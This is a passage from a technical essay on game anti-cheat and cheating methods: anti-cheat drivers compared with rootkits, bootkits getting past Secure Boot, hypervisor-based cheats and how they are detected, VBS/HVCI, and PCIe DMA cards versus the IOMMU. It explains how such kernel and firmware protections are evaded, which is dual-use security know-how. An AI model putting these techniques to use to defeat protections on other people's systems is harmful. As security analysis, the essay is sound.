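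The change log from Microsoft (2026) lists a workaround on 21 August and a resolution on 27 August. Microsoft resolved the problem by blocking the driver, at first only on PCs that were using it and had ARC Raiders installed, and planned to extend the block to other users in September. WinFuture warned that the lights on keyboards, mice and case fans might stop working properly until their makers supplied new drivers. Embark released its own patch for The Finals.

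This driver had mostly decorative uses, such as keyboard lighting, which matters less than a working game. Microsoft still took a week after acknowledging the problem to start blocking it. Hundreds of drivers are flawed, and some of them run equipment that people need.

### The comparison with rootkits

Dorner and Klausner compared anti-cheat with rootkits by giving each product one point for each of the seven properties it had. They considered a product rootkit-like if it reached four points. They also scored Flame, a rootkit that the security company Kaspersky Lab discovered in the Middle East in 2012.

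| Property | BattlEye | Easy Anti-Cheat | FACEIT | Vanguard | Flame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evades detection or analysis | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disguises its code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Starts with or before Windows | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Allows remote control | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Sends information out | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulates network traffic | No | No | No | No | Yes |
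| Is hard to remove | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

All four anti-cheat products disguise their code to slow down reverse engineers and send information about the machine to their makers. FACEIT and Vanguard passed the threshold because they also start with Windows and use evasive techniques. Vanguard hides parts of memory from other software by intercepting the Windows function that switches the processor between threads and letting only approved threads reach the hidden memory. This makes the game's data hard for a cheat to find, but malware could hide from antivirus software in the same way.

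FACEIT got its evasion point for how it treated virtual machines, which are copies of an operating system that run under a hypervisor. It refused to run in them, banned people who tried, and made players turn off Microsoft's Hyper-V. It also told players to disable memory integrity, a Windows protection for the kernel, so that it could monitor sensitive system processes more closely. Dorner and Klausner thought this made the machine much less secure. FACEIT got its fifth point because it gave no clear instructions for removing the software or undoing these changes.

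BattlEye and Easy Anti-Cheat start only with a protected game, and the researchers found no comparable evasion in either.

The scores depend heavily on how the researchers designed the test. Every property counts equally, so poor removal instructions weigh as much as control of the machine from start-up. BattlEye got the point for remote control mainly because it sends so much data to its servers, while Vanguard did not, even though Riot can disable or uninstall it remotely. Much of the evidence comes from reverse engineers and cheat developers, since the companies publish little. The total is also a poor measure of resemblance to real malware. Vanguard and BattlEye each share two properties with Flame, yet the researchers did not class BattlEye as rootkit-like.

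Vanguard would lose a point and fall below the threshold if it started only with the game, as Riot has allowed on sufficiently secure PCs since June 2026. Riot would probably not dispute that Vanguard starts early and hides memory, because Riot relies on both to stop cheats. The study's more useful finding is that the same techniques serve both purposes, so a player has to trust the company that uses them.

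### What the driver can see and what Riot collects

Many players worried about privacy when Vanguard appeared. The secret club member, who had taken part in Riot's bug bounty program, replied that they were worrying about the wrong thing, because an ordinary user-mode program can already read saved browser passwords, record keystrokes and steal banking details, and nearly all spyware runs in user mode. By this argument, a player who distrusts Riot that much should not install its games either.

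Hymes and colleagues wrote that the driver does not collect any information about the player's computer or send it to Riot, and that players can uninstall it at any time. They also said that Vanguard as a whole collects no more personal information than the older anti-cheat in League of Legends did.

Dorner and Klausner nevertheless gave Vanguard a point for sending information out, citing reports to Riot that include hardware identifiers and lists of loaded drivers. Both accounts can be true, because Riot's promise about collection covers only the driver, and the client communicates with Riot's servers. The comparison with League of Legends doesn't show what the older software collected. FACEIT's driver collects more than Riot says its own does. According to Dorner and Klausner, it constantly records which drivers and programs are running, and the software sends the record to FACEIT when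 the player opens the client.

### When attackers use the anti-cheat driver

A flaw in the anti-cheat driver may be a greater danger to players than any data the company collects. Ordinary spyware can steal passwords without kernel access, but kernel access greatly helps an attacker disable antivirus software or hide from it. Dorner and Klausner warn that an attacker who hijacked Riot's system for remotely disabling and uninstalling Vanguard could get that access on players' machines, though they don't report that anyone has done so.

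In August 2022 the security company Trend Micro reported that a ransomware attacker had used the anti-cheat driver from another game, the role-playing game Genshin Impact, to shut down antivirus software. The attacker brought a copy of the driver, so the victims did not need to have the game installed. The driver had a flaw, but Windows accepted it because it was legitimately signed. People who have never played the game are therefore also at risk, and they can't avoid that risk by declining to install anti-cheat software.

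Riot tries to find such flaws before attackers do. Hymes and colleagues reported that security experts inside and outside the company had reviewed Vanguard, and that Riot's bug bounty program had paid researchers almost two million dollars over six years. They also announced higher rewards for flaws in Vanguard. If a researcher finds a serious flaw, Riot can correct the driver or remove it from players' PCs. But an attacker who has kept an old copy can still load it on somebody else's machine until Microsoft blocks it.

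## Bootkits and hypervisors beneath Windows in the 2020s

An anti-cheat driver that starts with Windows has to rely on the copy of Windows that loaded it. Some cheats therefore alter Windows before the driver starts, and others run Windows on top of a hypervisor that the cheat developer controls.

### How a bootkit gets in first

None of Windows's protections are running while a PC is off. When somebody turns it on, the firmware starts the Windows Boot Manager, which begins loading the kernel into memory. Koskinas explains that a bootkit intercepts the kernel as it loads and changes its code in memory before any of it has run. The bootkit might switch off the check on driver signatures and PatchGuard, a Windows feature that looks for unauthorised changes to the kernel. Windows then loads the cheat's unsigned driver like any other. The kernel's file on the disk is unchanged, so an anti-cheat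 that compared it with a clean copy would find no difference.

Koskinas jokes about the support calls from customers whose PCs no longer start after they install one of these kits. A seller who can remove Windows's protections to load a cheat can also install ransomware.

### What Secure Boot checks

Secure Boot is the PC industry's defence against bootkits. The motherboard's manufacturer stores a set of public keys in the firmware. The firmware uses these keys to check the signature on each boot program, and blocks any altered boot manager. A genuine boot manager then checks the Windows files it loads, so each stage verifies the next, up to the kernel.

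The firmware keeps one list of certificates it accepts and another of certificates and programs it must reject. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* explains that Microsoft and the PC's manufacturer manage the first list, and Microsoft updates the second. Changing either list requires another key that the firmware recognises.

All of this depends on the firmware checking properly, because no earlier software on the PC can check the firmware. The companies that hold the private keys must also keep them secret. Every boot program with an accepted signature must be safe, or Microsoft must add it to the forbidden list once somebody finds a flaw.

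The owner can also turn Secure Boot off in the firmware settings, so it hinders a cheater only in games that refuse to run without it. Valorant requires it on Windows 11, but League of Legends does not. Koskinas gives this as the reason such cheats are more popular in League.

### BlackLotus and the slow repair

The best-documented failure of Secure Boot came from a signed program that was unsafe. In March 2023 the security company ESET (2023) published the first analysis of a bootkit that got past Secure Boot on a fully updated copy of Windows 11. ESET identified it as BlackLotus, which had been on sale on hacking forums for $5,000 since at least October 2022. It exploited a flaw that Microsoft had fixed in January 2022. The fix replaced the faulty boot files on updated PCs, but the old files still had valid signatures and Microsoft had not added them to the forbidden list. BlackLotus could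 therefore bring its own copies of them, much as a cheat's installer brings a flawed driver.

WeLiveSecurity's *BlackLotus UEFI bootkit myth confirmed* (2023), ESET's technical report, quotes the seller's advertised claim that nobody could revoke the vulnerable files because the flaw affected hundreds of them. Revocation was awkward because any PC, installation disc or recovery drive that still depended on a revoked file would no longer start.

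Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023) describes the repair. Microsoft first tried to list the vulnerable boot managers one by one. In April 2024 it changed its approach and prepared to forbid the 2011 certificate behind all of its older boot managers, which would block every one of them at once. A PC has to go through this in a strict order:

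1. The firmware learns to accept a new certificate, issued in 2023.
2. Windows installs a boot manager signed under the new certificate.
3. The firmware adds the 2011 certificate to its forbidden list.
4. The firmware stores a minimum version number, and any boot manager with a lower number refuses to run.

If the third step came first, the PC would reject its own boot manager, so Microsoft built the update to prevent that. The fourth step makes later repairs easier, because Microsoft can retire a flawed boot manager by raising the minimum number.

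The change is hard to undo, since even reformatting the disk does not make a PC accept the old certificate again. Some firmware also fails to store the new lists. Microsoft had to withhold the update from certain HP machines until their owners installed new firmware, and from PCs with Qualcomm's firmware. It therefore left the whole repair off by default. Microsoft intends to make the repair compulsory eventually, but has promised only to wait until at least January 2026 and to give customers at least six months' notice. A cheater who declines the repair can presumably keep Secure Boot on, as the game requires, and still start one of the old boot managers.

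The 2011 certificates have since expired, two in June 2026 and the last, which covers the Windows boot manager, on 19 October, according to Pixel Magazine's *Certificados do Secure Boot expiram hoje, vê já o teu Windows* (2026). Microsoft says that PCs without the 2023 certificates will continue to start normally, so expiry, unlike revocation, does not stop their firmware from accepting boot files signed under the old ones. Those PCs can no longer receive additions to the forbidden list, so they will remain vulnerable to any boot flaw discovered later.

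More forgotten files became public in July 2026. Harper (2026) reports in *Forgotten Microsoft-Signed Bootloaders Let Hackers Bypass Secure Boot For 11 Years* that they were outdated shims, small signed programs that start another boot program, usually for Linux.

### Reading the game from outside Windows

A bootkit changes the kernel, and an anti-cheat driver may detect the changes. A cheat hypervisor can leave Windows unmodified, because the cheater installs Windows and the game inside a virtual machine and runs the cheat outside it.

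The cheat runs outside the virtual machine and finds the game's data by following two address translations. Each program uses its own private memory addresses, which Windows maps to physical addresses. In a virtual machine, the processor then translates these into the real physical addresses, using a table that the hypervisor controls. The cheat can read both sets of tables, work out where an opponent's position is stored in real memory, and copy it. It does this without opening a handle or loading a driver in Windows, so it triggers none of the anti-cheat driver's callbacks.

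Karkallis and Blasco Alís (2025), in *VIC*, built such cheats for Fortnite, Team Fortress 2 and BlackSquad. They ran an ordinary copy of Windows in a virtual machine under Linux, on a laptop with a two-core processor. Their wallhack drew its boxes in a transparent window on the Linux side, where software inside Windows could not detect it. Their triggerbot, which fires when an enemy is in the crosshair, sent clicks through the virtual machine's emulated mouse, which Windows could not distinguish from real ones. The wallhack slowed Team Fortress 2 only from 60 frames a second to 57.

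A far slower variant had the hypervisor interrupt the game whenever a value changed, instead of checking the value repeatedly. The hypervisor could watch only a whole page of memory, normally 4,096 bytes, and unrelated data on that page triggered hundreds of interruptions a second. Team Fortress 2 dropped to five frames a second. The researchers suggest that game developers could exploit this by putting valuable data on the same page as code that runs constantly. That would not affect cheats that read the page at intervals, the method that worked well.

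The researchers played with each cheat for at least an hour in 2022, and some weeks later none of their accounts had been banned. This is only modest evidence that such cheats are undetectable, because the companies' servers had little suspicious play to examine. In public matches, the researchers aimed their triggerbot slightly off target and left before they could affect the result. After they reported the method, Fortnite's team asked them to play at agreed times so that it could collect data, and then stopped the game from starting in a virtual machine.

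Cheat Engine includes another kind of hypervisor, which runs beneath a copy of Windows that is already installed. The user doesn't have to set up a virtual machine, but the cheat program must run and draw in the same copy of Windows as the anti-cheat, so the anti-cheat can look for both the program and anything it draws. Users also complained that the hypervisor crashed.

### Looking for the hypervisor

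A hypervisor lets most instructions run directly on the processor, so games remain playable. Some instructions always force the processor to stop the virtual machine and hand control to the hypervisor. One is CPUID, which programs use to identify the processor's model and features. Quarkslab's *A virtual journey from hardware virtualization to Hyper-V's Virtual Trust Levels* describes how the hypervisor looks up the reason for the stop and responds to it before the virtual machine resumes.

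Switching to the hypervisor and back takes 1,200 to 2,000 processor cycles on average, according to Secret Club's *How anti-cheats detect system emulation* (2020). At three billion cycles a second, 2,000 cycles take less than a millionth of a second, but a program can easily measure that delay. The anti-cheat reads the processor's cycle counter, runs CPUID and reads the counter again. If the difference is much larger than it should be on real hardware, a hypervisor has probably intervened.

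BattlEye and Easy Anti-Cheat both used this test in 2020, but a hypervisor can also control the counter and report a smaller difference. Some stricter anti-cheat systems used a second counter that is harder to falsify, and compared CPUID with an instruction that takes longer on real hardware but never involves the hypervisor. If CPUID is slower, something has intercepted it. Karkallis and Blasco Alís mention a separate hardware timer as another option. A hypervisor that tampers with that timer risks disrupting sound and video, which a cheater would notice during a game.

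Anti-cheat software can also detect a hypervisor by checking for behaviour that a real processor would never show. For example, a hypervisor may hide itself by reporting that the processor's virtualisation features are off, but the anti-cheat can expose this by running an instruction that works only when they are on. A real processor also returns an error when a program tries to read a register that doesn't exist, but under VMware, a commercial hypervisor, some of these reads returned random data. Such tests worked well at first because many cheat sellers were using slightly modified versions of open-source hypervisors that were written for teaching and not designed to avoid detection.

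Secret Club nevertheless found the checks in BattlEye and Easy Anti-Cheat disappointing, and said that FACEIT and some other league operators did more. Two years later, Karkallis and Blasco Alís did nothing extra to hide their hypervisor and could still play. Fortnite's later ban on virtual machines suggests that they could be detected and that the game had previously tolerated them.

### When every honest PC has a hypervisor

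Game companies had reason to tolerate hypervisors, because many honest players use virtual machines for work or run Windows with Hyper-V turned on. Hyper-V has become much more common since Microsoft built Windows security features on it. On a PC with those features turned on, CPUID goes through a hypervisor and takes longer, even if the owner has never installed a cheat. An anti-cheat that banned everyone who failed the CPUID timing test would ban a large share of the people with new PCs.

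FACEIT avoided the ambiguity by making players turn Hyper-V off. Other companies have to work out which hypervisor is running and whether it is monitoring the game. Researchers cited by Karkallis and Blasco Alís have proposed looking for signs of that monitoring, such as the effects of watching memory, but a cheat that reads memory only occasionally leaves few signs.

### Microsoft takes the layer first

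Virtualization-based security (VBS) runs Microsoft's hypervisor beneath Windows, so a cheat that loads later can't take the hypervisor's place. Microsoft's *Virtualization-based Security (VBS)* states the design's central assumption, that an attacker may compromise the Windows kernel. VBS therefore moves the most important security checks somewhere the kernel can't reach.

Hyper-V does this by running two environments side by side. The normal one contains the Windows kernel, all the drivers, the game and the anti-cheat. The other contains a much smaller Secure Kernel, which loads no third-party drivers. Both have code running in ring 0, but the hypervisor gives them different rights to physical memory. The Secure Kernel can inspect the normal kernel and periodically checks it for unauthorised changes, but the normal kernel can't read or change the Secure Kernel's memory, even by changing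 its own page tables.

HVCI, which Windows calls memory integrity, uses this separation to control which code may run in the normal kernel. When Windows loads a driver, code in the secure environment checks the driver's signature. The hypervisor lets the processor run code from the driver's memory pages only after the driver passes. HVCI also ensures that a kernel page is never both writable and executable, so an attacker can't get code approved and then alter it.

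A cheater's installer can use a flawed signed driver that isn't yet on any blocklist to write to kernel memory and turn off the signature requirement in the normal kernel. But the cheat's unsigned driver still fails the signature check, because that check takes place in the secure environment.

The installer might next copy the cheat's code into a writable data page in kernel memory, then mark that page as executable in the normal kernel's own tables. Both steps succeed, but the processor also checks the hypervisor's table, which still forbids running code from that page, so it raises an error at the cheat's first instruction. The installer's last option is to overwrite part of a driver that Windows has already approved, but the hypervisor blocks all writes to those pages because they are executable.

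HVCI blocks unsigned drivers, but a signed driver with a flaw can still run. If that driver lets ordinary programs read any part of memory, a wallhack can use it. Koskinas values VBS partly because turning it on also activates Microsoft's driver blocklist, which blocks some of these flawed drivers.

Code that runs before VBS starts can also undermine it. BlackLotus could disable HVCI because it took control earlier in the boot process, which is why Riot wants Secure Boot on as well. Even when a PC reports that both features are on, Hyper-V may be running on top of another hypervisor, an arrangement Microsoft supports for VBS inside virtual machines. For better evidence, an anti-cheat needs a record of the start-up process that software on the PC cannot rewrite, which measured boot is meant to provide.

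### Bugs in the Secure Kernel

If an attacker took over the Secure Kernel, they could approve their own code and HVCI would be useless. Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, examined the design in *SiSyPHuS Win10* and judged it good in general. It found that the secure environment exposed little to attackers and that Microsoft strictly controlled which programs could run there. The analysis covered versions of Windows 10 from 2016 and 2018 and concentrated on the architecture, which can be sound even if the code implementing it contains mistakes.

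In *Analysis of Windows Secure Kernel security bugs*, a master's thesis at Radboud University, Jagt (2025) looked for such mistakes. Microsoft usually describes a corrected bug in a single sentence, so Jagt compared the Secure Kernel's code before and after updates to find what had changed. He then built a test machine on which he could pause and inspect the Secure Kernel, and triggered one of the corrected bugs. By searching for the same faulty pattern elsewhere, he also found a new bug that Microsoft had not yet fixed.

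Jagt could not use what he had found to take control of the Secure Kernel, because Microsoft had hardened it in several other ways. For example, the Secure Kernel loads partly at unpredictable addresses, so an attacker who can overwrite memory may not know where to write. The hypervisor's memory permissions also apply to the Secure Kernel's own code. Jagt concluded that he would need additional bugs to get past these defenses.

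Jagt knew nothing about the Windows kernel when he started, but he still found a new bug within one student project. Few outsiders had studied this code, and he could find only one earlier academic work on it, so it probably contains more bugs. An experienced team with several bugs to combine might get further. The Secure Kernel makes an attack considerably harder, but Microsoft will have to keep fixing it like any other software.

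Most cheaters have the easier option of leaving VBS off and playing a game that allows it. In June 2026, only about 34% of Riot's weekly players had turned on every security feature the company wants, including Secure Boot, VBS and HVCI. About 3% had hardware that could not support them all. The rest had suitable PCs but had left at least one feature off, and Riot was unwilling to lock out so many honest players.

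## Memory-reading cards and the IOMMU, up to May 2026

Bootkits and cheat hypervisors run on the gaming PC's own processor, so anti-cheat software has some chance of finding their code or noticing the time they take. A plug-in card can copy the game's memory without running anything on that processor. Security researchers built affordable cards of this kind to test computers' defenses against intruders, and by 2018 Counter-Strike players were using them to cheat.

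### A card that needs no driver

PC makers allow direct memory access (DMA) because it saves the processor work. When a network card receives a large file, it writes the data to memory itself and alerts the processor when it has finished. The card's driver sets aside an area of memory for this purpose. But Dumitru, Kennell and colleagues (2025) explain in *Thunderhammer* that a malicious card can potentially reach all of the machine's memory, even if the driver meant it to use only that area.

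Ulf Frisk, who tests the security of online banking in Sweden, showed that an attacker could exploit this cheaply. As a hobby, he wrote PCILeech, a toolkit that lets one computer read and alter another's memory through a PCIe card. *Public FPGA based DMA Attacking* presented a version in 2017 that cost $495 for the board and $66 for its USB connection. The board used an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the owner can reprogram, so Frisk could control exactly what it sent over the PCIe bus.

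This card read 75 megabytes a second, so copying all the memory of a PC with 16 gigabytes would take about three and a half minutes. A wallhack needs far less data. If the players' positions and health fill 10 kilobytes, reading them 60 times a second uses less than 1% of the card's speed. An earlier card had cost $195 and read twice as fast, but it used 32-bit addresses, which reach only the first 4 gigabytes of memory, and it could lock up when a read failed.

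The second computer reads memory by sending an address to the card over a USB cable. The card then sends a request for that address along the PCIe bus. The gaming PC's memory controller, the circuit that handles memory requests, fetches the data and returns it to the card, which sends it back through the cable. None of the anti-cheat driver's callbacks run. Intel's *Using IOMMU for DMA Protection in UEFI Firmware* concludes that software checks are no use because the device, not the processor, starts the transfer.

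This confused some driver developers. In a forum discussion titled *Detecting PCIe DMA based cheating hardware in online games*, Anton Bassov asked how a card could start a transfer when no program on the machine it was plugged into had told it to. He worked out that the instructions come from the second computer. Peter Viscarola, another participant, added that a sufficiently capable card could generate the requests itself. PCILeech doesn't need a driver on the gaming PC, which helps cheaters because an anti-cheat could look for one.

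The card can look different from a graphics card and use a different kind of connection. The small M.2 slots that hold disks and Wi-Fi cards can carry PCIe, and so can a laptop's external Thunderbolt ports. Dumitru and colleagues connected a PCILeech card to a Thunderbolt port through an expansion box sold for adding ordinary PCIe cards to small computers.

### From raw memory to a map of the players

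The card sends raw memory to the second PC, which has to find the game in it. Like a cheat hypervisor, the second PC follows the game's address tables to the players' positions. It can locate those tables through the list of running programs in kernel memory. But the cheat program runs on the second PC, which the anti-cheat software can't inspect.

ESEA, which ran Counter-Strike leagues with its own anti-cheat, described an early version in *Cat And Mouse*. The second PC sent the players' positions to a single-board computer. The cheater's phone connected to that computer over Wi-Fi and drew the positions, so nothing had to appear on the gaming PC's screen. The cheats ESEA described in this form only read memory, but the same card could also write to it, for example to help the player aim. Tom's Hardware's *Valorant anti-cheat update soft-bricks $6,000 cheating hardware* describes a common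 addition in 2026, a controller that passes the second PC's commands to the gaming PC as ordinary mouse and keyboard input.

Cheaters had moved to these cards after ESEA blocked an easier method. They had previously connected small computers between the gaming PC and the network to decrypt the game's traffic and sometimes insert their own, until ESEA learned to recognise those devices and then block them. The cards cost more. ESEA put the hardware at between a few hundred dollars and about a thousand, and saw complete cheats on sale for $1,500 to $5,000, so buyers were evidently paying for the developers' skill as well as the board.

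Some players used memory-reading cards in organised competition. In November 2018, ESEA removed a player called Ra1f and two of his teammates from a live league match and banned their accounts for two years. Dexerto's *CS:GO hacker showcases cheating device after being banned during official match* (2018) reported that Ra1f then showed his device to the public. Sellers had advertised such cheats as undetectable. Frisk has since described PCILeech as the standard toolkit for PCIe attacks among researchers, governments and game cheaters.

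### Checking whether a card is what it appears to be

Although anti-cheat software can't observe the card's reads, it can detect that the card is installed. Every PCIe device has a block of data called its configuration space, which identifies the maker and model and lists the device's features. Windows uses this data to choose a driver, and anti-cheat software can use it to block any card with the identifiers of a known cheating device.

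Cheat developers soon learned to change those identifiers. ESEA noted that one device, which had appeared in leaked photographs, was losing popularity because its identifiers were hard to change. With an FPGA, a developer can copy the identifiers of a real network card, and Windows will list the cheating card as that network card.

The anti-cheat then has to check whether the card behaves like the real product. Viscarola suggested ignoring the identifiers and comparing other features, such as the number and size of the memory areas through which the processor controls the device. kernullist, in *About PCIe DMA Cheats*, a technical guide for defenders, describes many more checks:

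- **Connection:** A PCIe connection consists of up to 16 parallel lanes. A card that identifies itself as a graphics card but uses only one lane is suspicious, unless the slot has only one.
- **Interrupts:** A working device normally alerts the processor when something happens. A poor imitation may never do so, even after its driver has set it up.
- **Reset:** Software can tell many devices to reset themselves. A crude imitation acknowledges the command and carries on as before.
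- **Serial number:** Some devices carry a number that should be unique. If a seller copies one real card's number into every unit, several players will appear to own the same card.

These checks work because copying a device's description is much easier than reproducing the whole device. The chip's built-in PCIe circuits also fix some of the card's behaviour, so the cheat developer can't fully control it. But any one check can give a misleading result, and the anti-cheat has to use the interfaces that Windows provides. kernullist warns that if a driver reads a device's configuration space by other means, Windows may block the driver, and on some PCs Windows will crash.

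ESEA said that it could detect cards even when they were disguised as legitimate devices, and that it was banning customers and developers. Anti-Cheat Expert, which sells anti-cheat software to game studios, compares each PCIe device with a library of standard ones and interferes with any DMA card it finds. FACEIT told players that it would eventually catch anyone using such hardware, according to Dust2.us' *FACEIT claims to be able to detect DMA cheats*. It also said that most videos of cheats working on its servers were scams. The companies have good reason to keep their methods secret, but they gave no detection rates, so outsiders can't tell how many cards they miss.

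Cheat developers responded by reproducing more of the real device. Tom's Hardware describes cards whose altered firmware makes Windows treat them as network adapters or USB expansion cards. By 2026 many cards were disguised as disk controllers using SATA or NVMe, the two standard ways of connecting a disk. This is a good disguise because almost every gaming PC has a disk controller of this kind, it moves large amounts of data by DMA, and Windows can run it with a standard driver. Koskinas says that disabling DMA cards would be easy if sound cards, Wi-Fi adapters and other legitimate devices did not also rely on DMA.

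### How the IOMMU blocks a read

An anti-cheat does not have to recognise a card if it can stop the card from reading the game. The hardware for this is the input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), which processors have offered since about 2008. It sits between the PCIe devices and memory and translates the addresses the devices send. Each device can have its own translation table, which Windows fills with the areas of memory the device needs.

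Memory comes in pages of 4,096 bytes. Suppose the driver of a network card needs one page for incoming data. Windows reserves physical page 300,000 and adds an entry to the card's table that maps device page 5 to it, with permission to read and write. These numbers are only an illustration. When the card requests device address 20,580, the IOMMU handles the request as follows:

1. It looks at the device's position on the PCIe bus, which accompanies every request, and finds the table for that card.
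2. It divides the address into a page number and a position within the page. Since 5 × 4,096 = 20,480, the address is byte 100 of device page 5.
3. It finds the entry for device page 5, which points to physical page 300,000 and allows reading.
4. It sends the request on to physical address 300,000 × 4,096 + 100, or 1,228,800,100.

Now suppose the card is really a cheating device and an opponent's position is stored at byte 64 of physical page 500,000. The cheat requests address 2,048,000,064, which would be correct on a PC without an IOMMU. The IOMMU interprets this as an address on device page 500,000, which has no entry in the card's table. It blocks the request, records a fault, and the card receives an error.

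The IOMMU looks up every address the card sends in the card's table, and no entry there leads to the game, so trying other addresses doesn't help. The card also has no information about which addresses Windows has made available to it. Without an IOMMU, as Viscarola explained, a card can start at address zero and read to the end of memory.

Faults can also help identify a cheater. The IOMMU records which device caused the fault and the address it requested, and kernullist notes that a legitimate device with a correct driver rarely causes faults. A card that keeps causing them is probably trying to read memory outside its area. However, Windows doesn't reliably give anti-cheat drivers the whole record, so they may have to infer some faults from other errors.

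Frisk pointed out in 2017 that many PCs had an IOMMU but did not use it. Wang, Shen and colleagues reported in *DMAAUTH* (2024) that most systems still kept it off because it reduced performance. Cheating cards benefited from this. The PCILeech devices that Dumitru and colleagues examined were designed, as supplied, to work only with the IOMMU disabled. A cheater could switch off the IOMMU in the firmware settings and play any game that did not require it.

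Even an active IOMMU protects only the memory Windows leaves out of a device's table. When Frisk tested a PC with virtualization-based security (VBS) turned on, his card could not reach the hypervisor or the Secure Kernel, and it could read but not change ordinary executable pages. But it could both read and write normal data pages, where a game keeps its players' positions. Koskinas explains that Riot uses the IOMMU to mark the game's memory as unreadable, so any attempt to read it causes a fault.

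The IOMMU also has weaknesses. It grants access a page at a time, so a device that needs 200 bytes can also reach whatever else is on the page. Windows or another operating system may also delay removing an old translation to save time, and until it is removed, the device can still access memory that its driver has released. Wang and colleagues cite attacks of both kinds. A wallhack would gain little from these attacks unless the game's data happened to be on one of the exposed pages.

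Dumitru and colleagues tried to affect memory outside the area their device was permitted to access. The device read nearby rows of memory cells so rapidly that electrical interference changed bits in another row. In principle this could defeat the IOMMU, since the device sends only permitted requests. But changing a few bits falls far short of reading an opponent's position, and careless changes might crash the PC.

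A cheater who already has code in the kernel can take the more direct route of rewriting the IOMMU's tables, which are stored in ordinary memory, if no hypervisor protects them. The defence against cards therefore depends on the defences against flawed drivers and bootkits.

### Devices that do not support remapping

The IOMMU can restrict a device properly only if the device's driver gets a device address from Windows and passes it to the hardware. Some older drivers pass physical addresses instead, and the device would stop working if the IOMMU translated them. Microsoft therefore lets driver developers opt in to the translation, which it calls DMA remapping.

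According to Microsoft, if somebody plugs an external device with an incompatible driver into a locked laptop, Windows by default blocks the device until an authorised user signs in or unlocks the screen. This stops a thief who finds the laptop unattended, but not a cheater, who is the authorised user and signs in before starting the game.

Koskinas says that a good percentage of players still use a few devices that don't support remapping, which leaves gaps in the IOMMU's protection. Requiring remapping for everyone would stop some honest players from using their hardware, but if Riot exempts those devices, a cheater's card can presumably imitate one and get the same exemption.

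Riot has applied the strict rule to selected players. Koskinas wrote in June 2026 that for the past year the company had been placing full IOMMU restrictions on high-ranked Valorant players who were cheating with DMA cards. Honest players with incompatible devices could keep using them as long as Riot did not suspect them of cheating.

### The motherboard flaw of 2025

The IOMMU must also start working early enough to stop a cheating card from doing any damage. Microsoft's *Kernel DMA Protection (Memory Access Protection) for OEMs* tells PC makers to put every DMA-capable device behind an active IOMMU, including during boot. The firmware should therefore turn the IOMMU on early and report this to Windows.

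In 2017, Frisk demonstrated an attack with a card on a PC without this protection. The card altered a function that the firmware runs as it hands control to Windows, and that function then changed the Windows kernel in memory. VBS was enabled, but its checks on kernel code had not yet started, so they did not prevent the change. Once Windows was running, Frisk could execute his own code in it.

In 2025 Nick Peterson and Mohamed Al-Sharifi, who work on anti-cheat at Riot, found that many motherboards were open to attack during startup. The firmware reported to Windows that protection against early DMA was active, but it had not set up the IOMMU correctly. A card could therefore write code into memory in the first seconds after power-on. Once the IOMMU started working, it could block the card's later requests, but the code was already in memory.

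Each of the four affected makers received its own entry in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws. For each maker, the table lists the chipsets (the chips that connect a processor to the rest of the motherboard) named in CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability in UEFI firmware modules prevents IOMMU initialization on some UEFI-based motherboards* (2025).

| Maker | CVE number | Chipsets named |
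|---|---|---|
| ASUS | CVE-2025-11901 | 13 Intel chipsets, from the 400 to the 700 series |
| Gigabyte | CVE-2025-14302 | Intel 600, 700 and 800 series; AMD 600 and 800 series and TRX50 |
| MSI | CVE-2025-14303 | None |
| ASRock | CVE-2025-14304 | None |

The centre, a clearing house for reports of security flaws, notified the four makers on 14 August 2025 and published its note on 17 December. By then the makers had begun to release corrected firmware. AMD said the flaw did not affect it, although Gigabyte was issuing updates for boards with AMD chipsets. Both can be true if the mistake was in the motherboard makers' firmware rather than in AMD's products. AMI, which supplies firmware code to motherboard makers, also said the problem was not in its code. The note lists Dell, HP, Lenovo and several other PC makers as "unknown", so the flaw may have extended beyond the four.

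In its statement, Gigabyte rated the flaw as medium, at 6.8 out of 10. The rating takes into account that an attacker needs physical access to the PC, which is a serious obstacle for most criminals but not for a cheater, who owns the PC and has already opened it to install the card.

The PC's owner has to install the fix. On ASUS boards, this means updating the firmware and then setting an option called "IOMMU DMA Protection" to full protection. A cheater who relies on the flaw has no reason to do this, so Riot began to refuse access to Valorant on some PCs until their owners had updated the firmware.

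It did this through VAN:Restriction, which applies to an account or a particular machine. Vanguard imposes a restriction after it detects suspicious hardware behaviour or statistical anomalies, and shows the player a message listing which features to turn on or which update to install. ItsGamerDoc stressed that a restriction is not necessarily an accusation, since the player's settings may only be too similar to those of cheaters. Riot was also considering the same requirement for everyone ranked Ascendant or above, the top three of the game's nine ranks.

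ItsGamerDoc said that if the flaw had gone unnoticed, it would have defeated every method then on the market for detecting or preventing DMA cheats, including other companies'. Code that a card plants before Windows starts can run in places that anti-cheat software doesn't normally check, so a complete bypass is plausible. But he didn't say how many cheaters had used the flaw, and a cheat would still have had to read the game's memory and hide its activity once Windows was running.

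### Fortnite's tournament rule

Epic Games took a simpler approach for competitions, requiring PC players to turn on Secure Boot, a TPM and the IOMMU for every Fortnite tournament from 19 February 2026. It had previously applied its requirements to only some tournaments. Epic's *New Fortnite Anti-Cheat PC Requirements and Latest Legal Action* explains that the IOMMU would help keep cheating hardware out of the game's memory.

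Epic estimated that about 95% of Fortnite's PC players had machines compatible with Windows 11. Most of those would already meet the requirements or could meet them without buying anything, though some would have to change their firmware settings first. In the comments on the announcement, a player who could not afford a new PC complained about the rule. Another pointed out that it covered only tournaments, so people with older machines could still play ordinary matches.

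Tournaments are a sensible place to start, because prizes give players more reason both to cheat and to spend an evening changing settings in order to enter. Epic can also sue tournament cheaters. It reported that during 2025 one of them ignored its lawsuit and the court ordered the cheater to pay $175,000.

Requiring the IOMMU made it harder to cheat with a card, because cheaters could no longer leave the IOMMU off. The requirement alone did not address cards that imitate devices exempt from remapping, and Epic did not say how Fortnite would handle them.

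### The "$6k paperweight"

In May 2026, Riot acted against cards that imitated disks. On 19 May, an X user called ogisada reported that a Vanguard update had blocked most of the cards that used SATA or NVMe firmware. According to ogisada, Vanguard displayed a warning about the IOMMU and a restart during the game, and the card stopped working. It reportedly stayed unusable even after the player uninstalled Vanguard, and only reinstalling Windows fixed it.

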